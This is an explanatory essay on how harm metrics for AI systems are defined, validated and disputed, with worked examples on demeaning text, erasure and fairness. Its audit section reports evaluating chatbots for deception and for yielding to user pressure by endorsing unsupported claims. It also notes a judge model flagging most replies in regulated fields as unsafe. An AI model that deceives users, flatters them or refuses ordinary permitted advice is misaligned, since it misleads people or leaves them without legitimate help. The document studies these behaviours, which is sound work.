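# Measuring harms from AI systems when their definition is disputed: how metrics are validated and revised

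## How harms from AI systems are turned into numbers

A harm metric assigns a number to how much of a given harm, or harmful behaviour, an AI system produces. The number might be the share of a chatbot's replies that demean a social group, or the share of conversations in which the chatbot misleads its user. Developers use such numbers to compare systems and to decide whether to release an update. Auditors and regulators use them to check what developers tell the public.

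No instrument measures demeaning text the way a meter measures a data centre's electricity use. People who agree that a chatbot can demean a group often disagree about which replies do so. Any measure of demeaning text therefore depends on someone's choice of definition, and of the prompts, judges and counting rules used to apply it. Psychologists and political scientists have long faced the same problem when measuring concepts such as intelligence and democracy, and AI researchers have adopted much of their vocabulary.

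### The four levels

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe four levels, from idea to number. The top level is the background concept, the broad everyday idea with all its competing meanings. For demeaning text, this concept includes every social group and every view of what it means to demean one.

The level below is the systematized concept, which is one explicit definition chosen from those meanings and precise enough to measure. Wallach and colleagues pick three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and begin with a definition that covers text with "dehumanizing or offensive associations". They consider this too loose, so they narrow it to patterns that a reader can identify in the text, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. They also give a rule for combining the patterns, which is to count the occurrences of each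 one and add up the counts.

The measurement instrument, which produces the number, consists of the prompts (the inputs used to get replies from the system), annotation rules, classifiers, thresholds and the rule for combining the results. Wallach and colleagues treat the choice of prompts separately, as a matter of sampling, but it can change the number as much as any other part. The number itself is the measurement. Work at the lower levels often leads people to revise the higher ones. For example, if annotators keep having trouble with the same kind of reply, the definition may need another clause.

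Evaluators skip the systematized concept more often than any other level, according to Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*. It is cheaper to ask paid annotators to label whatever they consider hateful. Wallach and colleagues point to StereoSet (2021) and CrowS-Pairs (2020), two widely used tests of stereotyping whose annotators had to decide for themselves whether a true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype.

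A written specification leaves less to the annotator's judgment. Agarwal and colleagues used a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) to help produce one for hate-based rhetoric. It includes a template for text that refers to a target group and conveys a hate expression toward it. The target group and the hate expression each have a list of permitted values, so a reader who thinks a list is too short can say what is missing. A target group can be a race, a religion or a caste, among others, and a hate expression can be a slur, a negative stereotype or a comparison with animals or disease.

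Measuring a harm requires more than defining it. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, describe every such task as measuring the amount of a concept in instances from a population. In their example, a team measures the prevalence (amount) of stereotyping (concept) in a search chatbot's responses (instances) during typical use (population). If the team leaves any of the four unstated, readers cannot tell what the number describes. A figure of 5% for ordinary users means something different from the same figure for testers trying to provoke the system, and Chouldechova and colleagues warn that adversarial testing will vastly overestimate how common a harm is in ordinary use.

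### A worked example: 1,000 replies

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its chatbot demeans a social group. In this invented example, the team collects 1,000 replies from 250 conversations with four replies each. Of the 1,000 replies, 800 answer ordinary requests and 200 answer messages meant to provoke.

A scorer then judges each reply. The scorer is a human or model judge together with its rubric (the written instructions), scale and threshold. Here a language model rates each reply from 0 (no demeaning pattern) to 4 (explicit dehumanization), and replies at or above the threshold of 2 count as demeaning. The judge rates 900 replies at 0, 52 at 1, 28 at 2, 14 at 3 and 6 at 4, so 48 count as demeaning. The aggregation rule turns these verdicts into one figure, here the share of replies that count as demeaning, which is 4.8%.

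In each further row below, the chatbot is the same and one part of the instrument differs.

| Part that differs | Counted as demeaning | Reported number |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original instrument) | 48 of 1,000 replies | 4.8% |
| Prompts: ordinary requests only | 8 of 800 replies | 1% |
| Prompts: provocations only | 40 of 200 replies | 20% |
| Judge: another model, same rubric | 30 of 1,000 replies | 3% |
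| Threshold: 1 instead of 2 | 100 of 1,000 replies | 10% |
| Threshold: 3 instead of 2 | 20 of 1,000 replies | 2% |
| Aggregation: conversations with at least one demeaning reply | 40 of 250 conversations | 16% |

All of these counts are correct, so the company could publish 1% and a critic 20% without either making an arithmetic mistake. The usual margin of error doesn't account for this difference, because it covers only chance variation in which replies were sampled. For 48 replies in 1,000, the 95% interval runs from about 3.6% to 6.3%.

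An audit's pass rate can depend on which model judges the conversations, how the judge is instructed and who plays the user. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for deception in conversation. xAI's Grok-4.3 played the user in 120 conversations, which GPT-5.5 itself then judged against a rubric of ten criteria, giving a pass rate of 82%. On the same transcripts, the pass rate was 80% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 as judge and 95% with Grok-4.3, so the failure rate was either 20% or 5% depending on the judge. Telling the judge to flag anything plausible gave a pass rate of about 80%, while telling it to flag only unambiguous evidence gave more than 90%. Using a different simulated user also raised the rate above 90%. Repeating the original judging five times moved the rate only between 81% and 83%, and new conversations under the same settings gave 82%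 to 87%.

Which system scored higher depended on the judge. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 by 82% to 64% when GPT-5.5 was the judge, but Opus 4.7 won by 97% to 80% when Opus 4.7 was the judge. Judges can also give similar totals while disagreeing on many individual transcripts. These two judges' totals for the GPT-5.5 transcripts differed by only two points, but they gave opposite labels to 26 of the 120.

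How an audit combines its criteria also affects the failure rate. In this audit, a transcript fails if it violates any applicable criterion. Suppose the judge raises a false alarm on each of k criteria with probability α, independently of the others. Fogliato and colleagues calculate that a blameless transcript then fails with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ. A 2% false-alarm rate on ten criteria would fail about 18% of blameless transcripts, which is as large as the whole failure rate in the original audit. The researchers offer the formula as simple arithmetic, not as an estimate of their judge's errors, which may well cluster. Still, splitting a rubric into finer criteria can lower a system's score while its behaviour stays the same.

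### Harmful outputs, harmful behaviour and harm suffered

The 4.8% in the example refers to harmful outputs, meaning single replies that meet the definition. Some harms appear only across several replies. A chatbot might joke about one group twice as often as about others, even though no single joke meets the definition. Fogliato and colleagues have a criterion for conversations in which the system yields to a user's pressure over several turns and endorses something it has no support for. These are harmful behaviour patterns, and measuring them requires examining a whole conversation or comparing many.

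*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluation into three layers: the system's capabilities (including its outputs), people's interaction with it, and its effects on society. Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as an example. Testers can learn from outputs alone how often a system gets facts wrong. Whether those errors deceive anyone depends on who reads the answer and how the product labels it, and any wider loss of trust depends on such things as whether a society has institutions that check facts. Tests at the first layer can indicate where harm is likely, but Weidinger and colleagues explicitly state that they do not assess the harm itself. For example, a test may count dozens of demeaning replies that only the testers ever read, while a single reply that a user posts online may reach thousands of people.

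### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports how people interpret and use a measurement. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) gives a clear example of unreliability. A statistical model of teaching quality scored a respected New York City teacher with more than 26 years' experience at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

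A judge model can also fail by keeping its verdict when it should change it, which is harder to notice because steady numbers look trustworthy. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that judged whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. The researchers made some edits that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as a change of register, and others that human annotators said should change it, such as making a claim cover more cases. At a matched setting, the judges kept their verdict after about 94% of the irrelevant edits and changed it after only 32% of the relevant ones.

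*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports that when GPT-4o-Mini judged the safety of its own replies in areas such as financial advice, its verdicts matched across six languages 100% of the time. The statistic that corrects agreement for chance was undefined, as happens when a judge gives every item the same label. A developer can't learn from such agreement how the judge would treat an unsafe reply.

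An error in what a metric counts can undermine a study's conclusion. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) revisits an experiment in which Rodrigues planted wrong facts in teams of three language-model agents. When every agent received its teammates' full outputs, the measured rate of hallucination (false statements presented as fact) rose from 0.492 to 0.658, and the first version of the study concluded that errors were spreading through the team. An independent re-run reproduced the rates, but Rodrigues withdrew the conclusion because the judge used to measure hallucination may have flagged any mention of a wrong value, including an agent's correct report that a teammate had the wrong city.

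The first runs did not save their outputs, so Rodrigues re-scored a later version of the experiment, in which the original judge had found a rise of 0.265. Three new judge models separated the values an agent asserted from those it attributed to someone else. The rise disappeared for asserted values (−0.021, 95% interval −0.046 to 0.004). Repeating the first measurement could not have exposed this problem. No human has yet checked the new judges' labels, and some later runs showed a small increase, so errors may still spread slightly.

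### Validity without an agreed answer

Psychologists worked on this problem long before chatbots existed. They usually validated a test by correlating its scores with an accepted standard, such as a psychiatrist's rating, but for a trait like rigidity the standard may be no better than the test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses cases in which no available criterion fully defines the quality being measured. It proposes construct validity, which involves specifying what the quality should and should not be related to, then testing the scores against all of those expectations together.

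People first judged temperature by feel, then found that a column of mercury roughly agreed with what they felt. The column proved steadier than touch and fitted into a theory of heat, and people came to trust it over their own sense of hot and cold. Temperature is an easier case than demeaning speech, though, because few people have a moral stake in how it is defined.

In 1987 the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that a measure's validity also depends on the consequences of using it. Wallach and colleagues apply this to measurements of demeaning text. They warn that a developer who uses the measurements to suppress such text may also block replies to members of the demeaned group who want help writing about their own lives.

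Political scientists already had methods for validating their measures when Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, set out the scheme of levels that Wallach and colleagues later adapted. Adcock and Collier insisted on separating disputes about concepts from problems of measurement. For example, if a country gets a middling score on a democracy scale, critics might object that the scale's definition of democracy was misapplied, or that the definition leaves out something essential.

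Jacobs and Wallach applied measurement theory to algorithmic fairness. They argued that many known harms come from a mismatch between a concept and the measure used to represent it, as when health-care software used patients' costs to measure their needs. They also argued that disputes over mathematical definitions of fairness were really about values, and that framing them mathematically excluded the people most likely to be affected.

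### Conceptual and operational disputes

A conceptual dispute is about what the harm is, while an operational dispute is about whether an instrument captures the harm as defined. In the demeaning-text example of Wallach and colleagues, members of a group might raise the conceptual objection that the list of patterns leaves out calling people with disabilities "inspirational". An audit of the software might find an operational problem, such as a bug that drops one of the patterns from the total. A programmer can fix the bug, but disabled people have more to contribute than programmers on whether "inspirational" demeans, and a written definition lets them challenge specific choices. This matters most for contested concepts, whose proper use informed people dispute because they carry a value judgement (the philosopher W. B. Gallie gave the classic account).

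In practice the two kinds of dispute overlap. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared six judge models. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated most replies in regulated fields unsafe, with the explanation that a language model should not give such advice. This is a disagreement about what safety requires, though in a table of agreement rates it looks like a difference in scoring.

The limits of a measuring instrument sometimes shape the definition of a harm. Fogliato and colleagues considered defining deception as intentional falsehood but decided against it, because a transcript alone does not reveal intent. Their audit counts any material misrepresentation, intentional or not. Anyone who thinks deception requires intent will object to every rate in the audit, and using a better judge or a larger sample would not resolve that objection.

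## Contested concepts and the definitions written to measure them

Some disputes about definitions can't be settled by any amount of evidence. The philosopher W. B. Gallie tried to explain why in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), where he compares two arguments about a painting. If one person thinks the artist used oils and another thinks tempera, they agree on what the words mean and can examine the paint. If they disagree about whether the painting is a work of art, they may disagree about what a work of art is, in which case examining the paint won't help.

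Gallie's main example is an invented sport, something like skittles, with no points and no referees. The champions are whichever team plays best. One team relies on speed, another on aim. Every bowler needs some of both, so the supporters are all watching the same game, but they rank its skills differently. Each group calls its own team the true champions and tries to win over the others.

### Gallie's conditions

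For Gallie, an essentially contested concept meets five conditions:

1. It expresses a value judgement, by crediting someone with a "valued achievement".
2. The achievement has several parts, although people judge it as a whole.
3. People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders of importance.
4. What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances, in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others use the concept differently, understands something of their criteria, and defends its own use against theirs.

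One possible objection is that such people are simply confused. The fast bowlers and the accurate bowlers may be attempting different things, and the argument would stop if each thing had its own name. In response, Gallie adds two conditions for defending the continued use of a contested concept. All sides must trace their use back to a shared exemplar, such as an admired early team, and it must be plausible that competition between them sustains or improves what they admired. For democracy, the exemplar is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality.

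Harms fit Gallie's scheme awkwardly, because a harm is not an achievement. The scheme can still apply if a harm is treated as falling short of one. Calling a reply demeaning, for example, means that it lacks the respect people deserve, and treating people with respect is the kind of achievement Gallie had in mind. With that adjustment, fairness, toxicity, erasure and fraud meet his conditions to very different degrees.

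Fairness best fits Gallie's account of an essentially contested concept. His examples include social justice, which has two rival descriptions: people should get what they merit, or everyone who co-operates should get what a worthwhile life requires. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness essentially contested. Researchers in the field generally know the definitions that rival their own and argue against them, and the long opposition to discrimination could serve as a shared exemplar. It is harder to tell whether competition between the definitions has improved anyone's understanding of fairness, and Gallie expected that question to be difficult in most cases.

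Toxicity also expresses a value judgement and has several parts. One influential definition covers "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion". But *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) points out that laws, platforms and datasets rely on overlapping but not equivalent notions of toxic, hateful, abusive and uncivil speech. Two teams can therefore publish toxicity rates without noticing that one counted swearing and the other counted attacks on minorities. The different notions share no obvious exemplar, so some of this dispute may simply be the confusion that Gallie's critic suspects.

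Erasure means, roughly, failing to acknowledge a group of people or something important about them, such as their language or history. What counts as adequate recognition changes as groups gain names and legal standing, so the concept is open in Gallie's sense. AI researchers borrowed the term from fields such as linguistic anthropology and have only recently begun to compare definitions, so they meet Gallie's fifth condition only in part.

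Fraud is as much a term of condemnation as the others, but people mostly agree on what it consists of. In common-law countries, it generally requires someone to knowingly make a false statement about something important, so that another person relies on it and suffers a loss. Most arguments about fraud concern the evidence, such as whether a seller knew that a car had been in a crash. Borderline cases still raise some conceptual questions, including what it would mean for a chatbot to know that its statement is false. Still, a metric for how often a chatbot helps people commit fraud should face fewer conceptual objections than a metric for erasure.

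Gallie's account can be useful even when a concept doesn't meet all of its conditions. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds that "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) meets several of these conditions, but leaves open whether the rival camps share an exemplar. Even this partial fit suggests that more evidence about what AI systems can do will not, by itself, end the dispute over whether they count as AGI. It seems reasonable to expect the same of disputes over fairness and erasure.

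### Rival conceptions and plain confusion

The supporters in Gallie's sport share the concept of being the champions but hold different conceptions of it, meaning more detailed views of what playing best involves. In measurement terms, the background concept contains all the rival conceptions, and a systematized concept spells out one of them. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) describes how widely the meaning of fairness varies between academic disciplines and advises against rigid definitions. Instead, it gives collaborators a list of headings for comparing their conceptions, such as who can violate fairness and what it protects.

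One way to tell rival conceptions from confusion is to have people describe their work without the disputed word. If the team that counts swearing and the team that counts attacks on minorities report their results under those names, they may find that they have nothing left to argue about. But if they run the same forum and have to agree on which comments to remove, they will probably still disagree, because they want different things from the forum.

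Some disagreements in research on harms disappear when the definitions are compared. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) noticed that an earlier list of harms separated erasure from "alienation" but defined them very similarly, so *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* treats alienation as a form of erasure.

### Can anyone measure a contested harm?

If some harms are essentially contested, there is an argument that no measure of them can be valid:

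1. A measure of a harm is valid only if it captures the concept of that harm.
2. To capture a concept, a measure must pick out the cases that belong to the concept's single correct content.
3. An essentially contested concept has no single correct content.
4. Some harms, such as unfairness and erasure, are essentially contested.
5. Therefore, no measure of those harms can be valid.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Premise 4 limits the argument by leaving out harms like fraud. Premise 3 goes further than Gallie, who argues that no general principle can decide between the rival uses of a contested concept. This leaves open the possibility that one use is correct but nobody can prove it. That possibility makes little practical difference, because evaluators who can't identify the correct use can't show that their measure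 matches it.

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) gives a reason to reject premise 2. It draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's observation that no single set of features defines all games, though different games share features in different combinations. If "fair" and "neutral" work the same way, each metric measures one cluster of features, and several metrics together cover more of the concept than any one alone, even if they are inconsistent. For example, researchers could measure a chatbot's political neutrality by how often it refuses political questions, how often it avoids them and how evenly it discusses them. This approach suits researchers who want to describe a system, but a regulator who must approve or reject the system still has to decide which metrics matter when they conflict.

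A more common reply is to reject premise 1 and treat a measure as valid or invalid relative to a stated definition. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024) argues that anyone who measures a contested concept has to choose which of its meanings to measure. Once evaluators write that choice down, others can test the measure against it. Someone with a different view of what demeans people may reject the claim that 4.8% of a chatbot's replies are demeaning but can still accept, after checking, that 4.8% of them match a published list of patterns.

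The definition of a contested concept needs its own defence, because even a bad definition can be measured accurately. A team could define erasure as any reply under ten words long and then measure it flawlessly. A good definition should cover the main things people mean by the word, leave out what they don't mean, and stay distinct from related concepts. Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026) applied criteria like these in workshops on erasure, described in *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*.

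Critics can respond that the dispute has only moved to who chooses the definition. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of a hiring tool that measures the quality of employees by their average salary over the last three years. Whoever chooses that measure decides what a good employee is, and people whose past employers underpaid them will score badly. Aguilera Briones describes a similar power over AGI, where whoever sets the working definition also sets the point at which a company can announce that AGI has arrived, which can move share prices and trigger regulation.

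The critics are right that the dispute moves into the choice of definition, but a written definition at least lets them challenge that choice. Aguilera Briones proposes auditing a definition's origins as well as its content: who wrote it, what they stand to gain, who certifies the results, whether outsiders can verify them, and who may revise it. When a chatbot's developer writes the definition, there is good reason for someone else to check both the definition and the score, though the developer's authorship alone doesn't make the definition wrong.

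### Writing a definition of erasure

Corvi and colleagues, linguists and machine-learning researchers at Microsoft, show in detail how to define a contested concept so that it can be measured. They started from an earlier account of erasure as a failure to recognize that social groups exist, which gives annotators little to look for in a text.

Corvi and colleagues begin by separating what a system does from what happens as a result, using the philosopher J. L. Austin's speech act theory. When someone at dinner asks "Can you pass the salt?", the locution is the choice and order of words, and the illocution is the purpose, here a request. The perlocution is the effects, which may or may not include someone passing the salt. Austin's followers often identify the purpose with the speaker's intention. Corvi and colleagues hold that AI systems have no intentions, so they rely on how a human reader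 would understand the text.

In their account, a representational harm occurs when an output helps to entrench a harmful social hierarchy, an arrangement that gives some groups more power, status or opportunity than others. They focus on hierarchies that people experience across society, such as those of race, gender and disability, and exclude rivalries such as those between sports teams.

To entrench a hierarchy, a text must mention it and also present it as right, give a reason for it, encourage people to act on it, or change its make-up, for instance by denying that one of its groups exists. A question about where the local gay community likes to meet does not entrench a hierarchy, because it brings up sexual orientation without ranking anyone.

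Corvi and colleagues treat entrenchment as happening when a system produces the text. This lets evaluators count outputs without following what readers come to believe. But it is an assumption, and a sceptic could reasonably question whether a reply that nobody reads can entrench anything.

The definition also has to distinguish erasure from stereotyping and demeaning language. Stereotyping treats the members of a group as alike and different from everyone else, and treats some trait as a test of genuine membership. Demeaning language sets a group apart in a way that disempowers it, without making any trait a test of membership. Erasure disempowers a group by making the people within a hierarchy seem more alike than they are. For example, a claim that bisexuality isn't real makes the range of human sexuality look simpler than it is.

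Corvi and colleagues list twelve patterns that an annotator can look for. Six are equalizing patterns, which present groups' needs, experiences or responsibilities as equal when they are not. Examples include playing down a group's persecution, blaming victims for their circumstances and refusing accommodations. The other six are homogenizing patterns, which treat groups or individuals as indistinguishable or shut them out. Examples include conflating two groups, denying that a group exists and calling for its exclusion.

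A team using the list must still decide who will annotate, how detailed the labels should be, and which hierarchies, groups and patterns to include. It must then define the remaining vague terms, add examples, counterexamples and borderline cases, and test the instructions.

These details change how people label sentences. Corvi and colleagues compared their approach with FairPrism, a 2023 dataset of 5,000 examples that annotators had labelled for stereotyping and demeaning content. FairPrism's creators consider "Sally is terrible at math" to be stereotyping, though less so than the same remark about women in general. Corvi and colleagues don't count it as a representational harm, because nothing in the sentence connects Sally's ability to being a woman. In another example, the speaker says women are like Ferraris, nice to admire but impossible to get. FairPrism's creators consider this neither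 stereotyping nor demeaning, while Corvi and colleagues consider it both. They expect annotators to agree more often when using their patterns, but they did not run an annotation study to find out.

A more precise definition still involves a value judgement. One of the equalizing patterns covers the opinion that a group shouldn't get special treatment. Many people believe that fairness requires treating everyone identically, and they would object to a metric that scores their opinion as a harm.

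### Definitions with blanks to fill in

In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (natural language processing), Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) leave more of these choices to evaluators but require them to state each one. They define erasure as the de-emphasis of a target in an object of analysis, compared with a better alternative. The alternative is better because it does less to reproduce background conditions, the social or historical patterns that the evaluator considers undesirable. The object and the alternative must both reflect the same base knowledge, the information that the system should draw on.

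In the main example, a system summarizes a news article about a police shooting and writes that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting". The object of analysis is the summary, the target is the role of the police, and the base knowledge is the article. The better alternative states that police officers shot and killed the man. The original wording de-emphasizes their role by omitting who fired. The background condition is a tendency in the media to play down police violence.

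Corvi and colleagues' list of patterns would miss this summary because the summary makes no claim about any social group. Liu and colleagues' approach can also handle omissions, because an evaluator can compare a summary with what it should have included. However, somebody has to write the alternative and choose the background conditions.

Published research often leaves parts of a harm's definition unspecified. Liu and colleagues reviewed nine earlier papers on erasure and found that the papers rarely described a better alternative. One 2023 study of "geographic erasure" measured how likely language models were to complete phrases like "I am from" with each country's name, and compared that likelihood with the country's share of the world's English speakers. Liu and colleagues find it unclear why that share is the right standard, and whether the study measures the erasure of countries or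 of the English speakers who live there.

Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, define unfairness in a similar way, with three blanks. An evaluator must specify the benefit or harm (b), the morally decisive factors that can justify different treatment (d), and the morally arbitrary factors that cannot (s). A system satisfies their principle, called fair equality of chances, if

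F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

for every value of d and every pair of values s and s′. F is the distribution of the benefit or harm. In words, people who are alike in the decisive factors should have the same chances, whatever their arbitrary characteristics. A single output can't show whether a system meets this condition, since the definition compares the chances of different groups.

The result can depend entirely on how the evaluator sorts the factors. Suppose a chatbot drafts reference letters for 100 men and 100 women with equal experience. Regardless of gender, it writes strong letters for 80% of people who have never taken a career break and 40% of those who have. If 10 of the men and 40 of the women have taken a break, 76 men and 64 women get strong letters.

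An evaluator who thinks a career break justifies a weaker letter will compare only men and women with the same history, find no gap, and call the chatbot fair. One who regards the break as morally arbitrary will find a gap of 12 percentage points and call the chatbot unfair. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't settle such disagreements, but it does show the two evaluators that they disagree specifically about career breaks.

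### Five outputs under two definitions

The choice of definition can change both the measured rate of a harm and which outputs count towards it. Suppose a tool condenses news articles into one sentence each, written in the article's own voice. The table labels five invented outputs under two definitions of erasure. Under Corvi and colleagues' definition, an output counts if its text matches one of the twelve patterns. To apply Liu and colleagues' definition, the evaluator has chosen three background conditions: the press tends to obscure police killings, overlook women scientists and treat bisexuality as unreal.

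| Article | Output | Corvi and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A study of bisexual adults' health | "Bisexual adults are simply undecided." | Erasure: denies that a group exists | Erasure: replaces the findings with a denial |
| Police officers shoot and kill a man | "A man died in an officer-involved shooting." | Not erasure: no claim about a social group | Erasure: hides who fired |
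| A woman leads two male colleagues to a discovery | "Mark Hill and John Reyes have discovered a new enzyme." | Not erasure: no claim about a social group | Erasure: leaves out the team's leader |
| An editorial opposes extra exam time for disabled students | "Disabled students should not get extra time in exams." | Erasure: argues against accommodations | Not erasure: reflects the editorial accurately |
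| A gay community centre reopens | "The city's gay community centre reopens on Monday." | Not erasure: mentions a group without ranking it | Not erasure: leaves out nothing important |

Two of the five outputs count as erasure under the first definition (40%) and three under the second (60%). The definitions give the same label to only two of the five.

The two definitions could produce similar rates and still disagree about which outputs are erasing. If the evaluator removed police killings from the background conditions, the second rate would fall to 40%, matching the first, but the definitions would still agree on only one erasing output, the sentence about bisexual adults. The first rate could also fall, to 20%, if someone who considers identical exam conditions fair removed the patterns about accommodations and equal treatment from the first definition.

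Even a detailed definition leaves some room for interpretation. One of the twelve patterns includes failing to recognize individuals, and an annotator might stretch it to cover the missing scientist. The annotation guidelines would have to state whether leaving someone out can count as failing to recognize them.

### Choosing the convenient definition

Until recently, the cost of labelling limited how many definitions a team could try. Researchers who paid people to read 10,000 texts usually had to commit to one definition, either their own or someone else's. *Measurement in the Age of AI* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) explains that a language model can now label the same texts under dozens of definitions for little money. This lets researchers see how much their conclusions depend on the definition and find borderline cases that show where it is vague.

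Researchers may try many definitions and report the one that gives the result they want. Dell and Rambachan compare the situation to the 1990s, when cheap computing let economists run thousands or even millions of versions of a statistical analysis, and they had to work out what made any one version credible. Cheap labelling creates the same problem at an earlier stage, when researchers decide what to measure. A developer who wants to show a low rate of erasure and a critic who wants to show a high one could each test fifty definitions and publish the one that best supports their case, without falsifying any labels.

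Dell and Rambachan cite a 2026 study by Bauman and colleagues that used language models to repeat 37 annotation tasks from 21 social-science studies. Even with state-of-the-art models, about 31% of the hypotheses led to incorrect conclusions. The researchers could make almost anything statistically significant by rewording the prompts. Rewording a prompt is a smaller change than choosing a new definition, so a motivated researcher who is free to choose the definition can probably influence the results at least as much.

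Asking several models to label the same texts is only a partial safeguard. Models often have similar designs and training data, so they may agree because they make the same mistakes.

In a companion lecture, *Construct Validity* (2026), Dell and Rambachan outline a possible remedy that applies Cronbach and Meehl's approach to a set of candidate measures. Researchers state the relationships they expect a good measure to show, discard the candidates that don't show them, and report the full range of results from the rest.

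Suppose a developer tries 20 definitions of erasure and gets rates between 1% and 12%. It requires each measure to correlate at least 0.5 with complaints from users in the affected groups and no more than 0.3 with reply length. Each measure must also give a clearly higher rate for a chatbot that engineers trained to ignore minorities. If seven definitions pass, with rates from 4% to 9%, the developer should report that range, widened for sampling error, and could no longer publish 1% by itself.

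The parties to a dispute may disagree about these requirements too. Someone who thinks complaints mostly reflect users' political views would drop the requirement about complaints, and different definitions might then pass. Dell and Rambachan accept that the requirements need support from theory, earlier research or knowledge of the setting, and they prefer a few well-measured requirements to many weak ones. They also recommend publishing by how much each measure passes or fails each requirement, so that a reader who rejects one can see which definitions it excluded.

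## Checking a definition with the people it concerns

A measure of erasure can pass every statistical test and still leave out much of what people in the affected groups mean by the word. Nguyen and colleagues looked for such gaps in the definition by Corvi and colleagues by discussing it with people who had not helped write it. They held six two-hour workshops in New York with 23 participants in all, whom they paid $75 per workshop. Any adult with experience of AI or online media could join. About half used AI professionally, for example as researchers or software engineers, while others worked in fields such as education and skilled trades.

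Nguyen and colleagues looked for evidence on eight criteria. Four are kinds of validity. Face validity means the definition looks reasonable, and content validity means it reflects the most important aspects of the concept. Substantive validity means the list of patterns is complete and contains nothing that doesn't belong. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measurements. Two more criteria, coherence and differentiation, come from political science. Coherence means the definition doesn't contradict itself, and differentiation means it stays distinct from similar concepts.

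The remaining criteria, salience and legitimacy, come from research on environmental policy. A definition is salient if it is relevant to stakeholders, and legitimate if it properly considers their differing values and concerns. A definition of erasure that covered only nationality could be coherent but have little salience for disabled users. If a developer wrote a definition without consulting anyone, its legitimacy would be doubtful even if most users would have accepted it.

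### Six activities

Each workshop had six activities, and each activity was meant to produce evidence on particular criteria.

| Activity | What participants did | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Experiences | Described similar harms from their own lives, before hearing the word "erasure" | Face, content and substantive validity; legitimacy; salience |
| Definitions | Defined erasure in their own words | Face and content validity |
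| Examples | Wrote sentences that they considered erasing | All except consequential validity |
| Labelling | Marked 40 sentences as erasure, harmful in another way, or harmless | Content validity, coherence, differentiation, salience |
| Handout | Read and criticized a simplified version of the definition | All except consequential validity |
| Scenarios | Discussed longer stories about AI systems | Consequential validity, legitimacy, salience |

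Nguyen and colleagues settled on this order after four pilot sessions. When participants saw the definition first, they found it too complex, and labelling sentences felt like a comprehension test. In another pilot, people said judging whether each other's examples were really erasure "felt bad", so the researchers stopped asking them to. They also removed speech act theory terms from the handout.

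### What participants confirmed

Participants mostly agreed with Corvi and colleagues. They described erasure as something that affects whole groups and reinforces existing disadvantage, which sets it apart from speech that is merely inaccurate or rude. The participants' examples matched six of the twelve patterns. One participant had identified as Taiwanese and was then told "you're a Chinese guy", which fits the pattern of failing to recognize a group.

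No participant offered an example of any of the other six patterns, which cover calls for identical treatment, refusals of accommodations and the exclusion of groups. Participants accepted these patterns after reading the handout, although they had some doubts about exclusion. Their acceptance is weaker evidence than examples they thought of themselves would be, because people who saw the definition tended to say it looked reasonable.

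The patterns the participants accepted include the contested one about opposing special treatment. Nguyen and colleagues report that the participants leaned liberal, and a more conservative group might have rejected that pattern.

### Boundaries they disputed

Participants questioned whether anyone can erase a dominant group. They often labelled "No straight people are allowed here" as harmful but not erasure, and did the same with a remark that white men have never been held back. Corvi and colleagues don't specify which groups and hierarchies qualify, so two teams applying their definition could label these sentences differently. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that an instrument could score severity, with higher scores for sentences about marginalized groups, but this would draw objections from anyone who thinks a sentence should get the same score whichever group it targets.

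Exclusion was another difficult case. Participants did not consider "This event is limited to women only" to be erasure, but they objected to a similar notice telling trans women to make their own spaces, because it implied that trans women are not women. For these participants, exclusion becomes erasure when it denies a group recognition or reinforces a harmful hierarchy. An annotator who relied only on the list of patterns might label both notices as erasure, because one example on the list is a notice that admits a single social group.

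Some participants also wanted to know who was speaking. One read the sentence "What have rich people contributed to the world anyway?", inferred that the speaker wasn't rich, and asked who can do the erasing. A chatbot has no place in any social hierarchy, but participants thought its words could carry more authority than an individual's. One considered Google more responsible for an AI summary than for search results from other people's pages. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the speaker should affect the label. If so, evaluators couldn't reuse labels from human conversations to judge the same sentences in a chatbot's replies.

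### Gaps they found

Several participants saw erasure in patterns that no single output reveals. In one scenario, a system writes love stories and always pairs a boy with a girl. A participant said this would be erasure if it kept happening after 100 prompts. To detect the pattern, an evaluator would have to compare the whole set of stories with some standard, such as the share of same-sex couples in the population, and people could dispute the choice of standard too.

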